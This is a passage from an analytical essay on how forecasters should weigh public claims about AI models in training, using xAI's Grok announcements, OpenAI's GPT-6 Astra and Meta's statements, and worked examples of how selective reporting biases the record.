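News reports often change a claim about training as they repeat it. Musk posted on 10 November that pretraining was done, that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning, and that the model was now in RL. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes the post correctly. But its summary says the company finished pretraining after cleaning the fine-tuning data, and refers to RL as "a positive feedback loop". A reader who saw only the summary would not know which stage the model had reached.

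Reported dates can also be later than the original announcement. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported that Musk had announced on 5 June that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model had finished training, and linked to another website's list of Grok news. His post was from 25 May. He may have repeated himself, but someone counting headlines would have recorded two milestones instead of one. Counting from the later date would also make it seem that Grok 4.5 was released to the public 33 days after training ended, not 44.

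The "nearly perfect" remark is less well sourced than the others. LatestLY (2026) took it from a post on X by an account called DogeDesigner, which attributed it to Musk without saying where or when he said it. The table therefore gives the date of that post. The remark may be older and could refer to an earlier plan for Grok 5 than the one xAI had in January.

Even an original post needs careful reading. In May Musk wrote that the model "has finished training", but he added in the same post that fine-tuning was under way and RL would begin in a few days. In November he wrote "Training (aka pre-training) is done". He evidently uses "training" to mean only the first stage. The May model still had all of its RL to do and needed six more weeks.

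### What the speaker gains

SpaceX made its prospectus public on 20 May. Axios expected the stock-market listing to be the largest ever (*Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026). Five days after the prospectus came out, Musk posted about the finished model. He forecast that it would be released between 8 and 15 June, and the shares were provisionally scheduled to start trading on 12 June.

According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's prospectus estimated its potential markets at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. Only 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users paid for it. The case for buying the shares therefore depended heavily on future models being better, so news of a larger model mattered a great deal that week.

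The motive is a reason to give less weight to the parts of the claim that nobody could check, such as "Evals look good", and more to the parts that would soon become public, such as the model's size and release. It doesn't make the claim false, and the model did exist.

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so lawyers check its wording, and a company is less likely to invent a training run there than in a post. This caution also keeps the wording vague. The prospectus confirms that Grok 5 was in training in May but doesn't give the stage of training, any test results or a date.

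Statements that seem to hurt the speaker are usually more credible. IBTimes UK reported that when someone asked Musk in November how Grok 4.8 compared with Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good". He also called his model "not yet incredible". This admission is probably the most reliable thing he said about any Grok model in 2026, since a developer has little reason to understate a product it is about to release. It hurt him less than it might seem, though, because Anthropic is one of SpaceX's largest customers and he promised in the same exchange that Grok 5 would soon do better.

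### Chip makers and the promise of more compute

Chip makers and executives often say that more computing will produce more capable models. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, calls the move to multiple trillions of parameters a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence. The scaling laws for loss strongly support this claim as a generalization about the industry, but it is much weaker as a forecast for one model because it leaves out the model's data and training methods.

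Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both have 1.5 trillion parameters, but Grok 4.6 scored 5 points higher.

Nvidia benefits from such statements because it sells the chips and invests in companies that buy them, including xAI in January's funding round. Outsiders can at least check its forecasts about its own products against results. Its January claim of a fourfold gain from Rubin has so far been too high by a factor of two or more.

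A chip maker's remark about a specific customer is more useful when it includes a number that the customer confirms, as with the 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can use that number to help estimate the compute in the run, but not to judge how well the run went.

### OpenAI and Meta

In August, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The claim held up, though the confirmation came from OpenAI itself and not from an independent check. The warning led to stricter controls and delays, which gave the company a reason not to exaggerate. But it also had some reason to exaggerate, because calling a model dangerous makes it sound very capable.

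OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but it had not done so when it warned about Astra. Either the model improved faster than OpenAI expected or the company was slow to write the new rules. Both are good reasons not to rely on a developer's promise that preparations will be ready in time.

In early September, OpenAI claimed unprecedented results from a model still in training. The model may have been GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI reportedly cancelled that same month. If so, the claim about its abilities could still have been true, but anyone who took it as a sign that customers would soon have the model would have been wrong. Forecasters should therefore estimate how capable a model is separately from whether the company will release it.

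The claim by Meta's AI chief that Watermelon had caught up to GPT-5.5 has a different weakness, because it compares a future product with a current one. OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July and followed it with GPT-6 Astra in September. A model that matches GPT-5.5 during training could be two generations behind when it comes out, unless it improves as much as its rivals do during the rest of its training.

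### Leaks and silence

Leaks can reveal things a company would rather keep quiet, such as a failed run or a cancelled model. The public learned from newspaper reports that the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra had been cancelled. But insiders have their own motives, and they often know only part of the work. The claim that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing its hardware partway through, for example, came second-hand from researchers at another organisation. A leak is more credible if several people confirm it separately, or if it includes a detail outsiders can later check.

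The most common useful detail is that a company has finished pretraining a model. A forecaster can estimate the release date from how long earlier models took to come out after that point. xAI released Grok 4.5 to the public 44 days after Musk announced the end of pretraining, and Grok 4.7 came out 66 days after he said pretraining was nearly finished. A similar leak about another company would suggest a release in roughly one to three months if it worked at xAI's pace. Companies that do more RL or longer safety tests will need more time, and some models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, are never released. The leak is also almost no evidence about quality, since disappointing models finish pretraining too.

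Some companies publish nothing about a model until they release it. Their figures then describe a finished product with a name, a price and stated settings, and outsiders can repeat the tests. Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2 even included a test on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher, 53.9% to 51.4%. But outsiders cannot judge how well such a company forecasts its own models. Before a release, forecasters have to rely on the time between earlier releases, the company's hardware and the trend in its past scores.

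### How selective reporting biases the record

How much a favourable remark should change a forecast depends on what the speaker would have said if the run were going badly. Suppose that 60% of training runs go well. A cautious company makes a favourable remark about 80% of its good runs and 10% of its bad ones. Out of 100 runs, that is 48 remarks about good runs and 4 about bad ones, so a remark raises the chance that a run is going well to 48/52, or 92%. The table adds two other invented speakers:

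| Speaker | Remarks on good runs | Remarks on bad runs | Chance of a good run after a remark | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious company | 80% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Habitual optimist | 90% | 70% | 66% | 33% |
| Company that never comments | 0% | 0% | n/a | 60% |

A positive claim about a model still in training is weak evidence if it comes from an optimist, who would probably have made it however training was going. Silence is a bad sign only if the person normally talks about how training is going. By this reasoning, the lack of published scores for Grok 4.8 nearly three weeks after Musk's post is mildly discouraging.

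Parallel runs make the problem worse. If a company trains seven models and each has a 30% chance of going well, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The company can then talk only about that model. Its statement would be accurate, but outsiders would be wrong to assume that the other six were going as well.

If a new model is exactly as good as its rival, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each of ten tests, the new model will win at least three about 95% of the time. A chart that shows a new model winning on "several key benchmarks" is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless the company chose the tests before seeing the results or also publishes the ones its model lost.

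Public records also favour forecasts that came true. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss is well known because it was accurate, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar predictions failed. xAI's claims about Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 are easy to score because those models came out, but its boldest claims, about Grok 5 and the 10-trillion-parameter model, still have no result. Leaving out these unresolved claims would make Musk's record look considerably better than it is. To avoid this, a forecaster can write down each claim and its deadline on the day it appears, and count it as missed if it hasn't come true by then.
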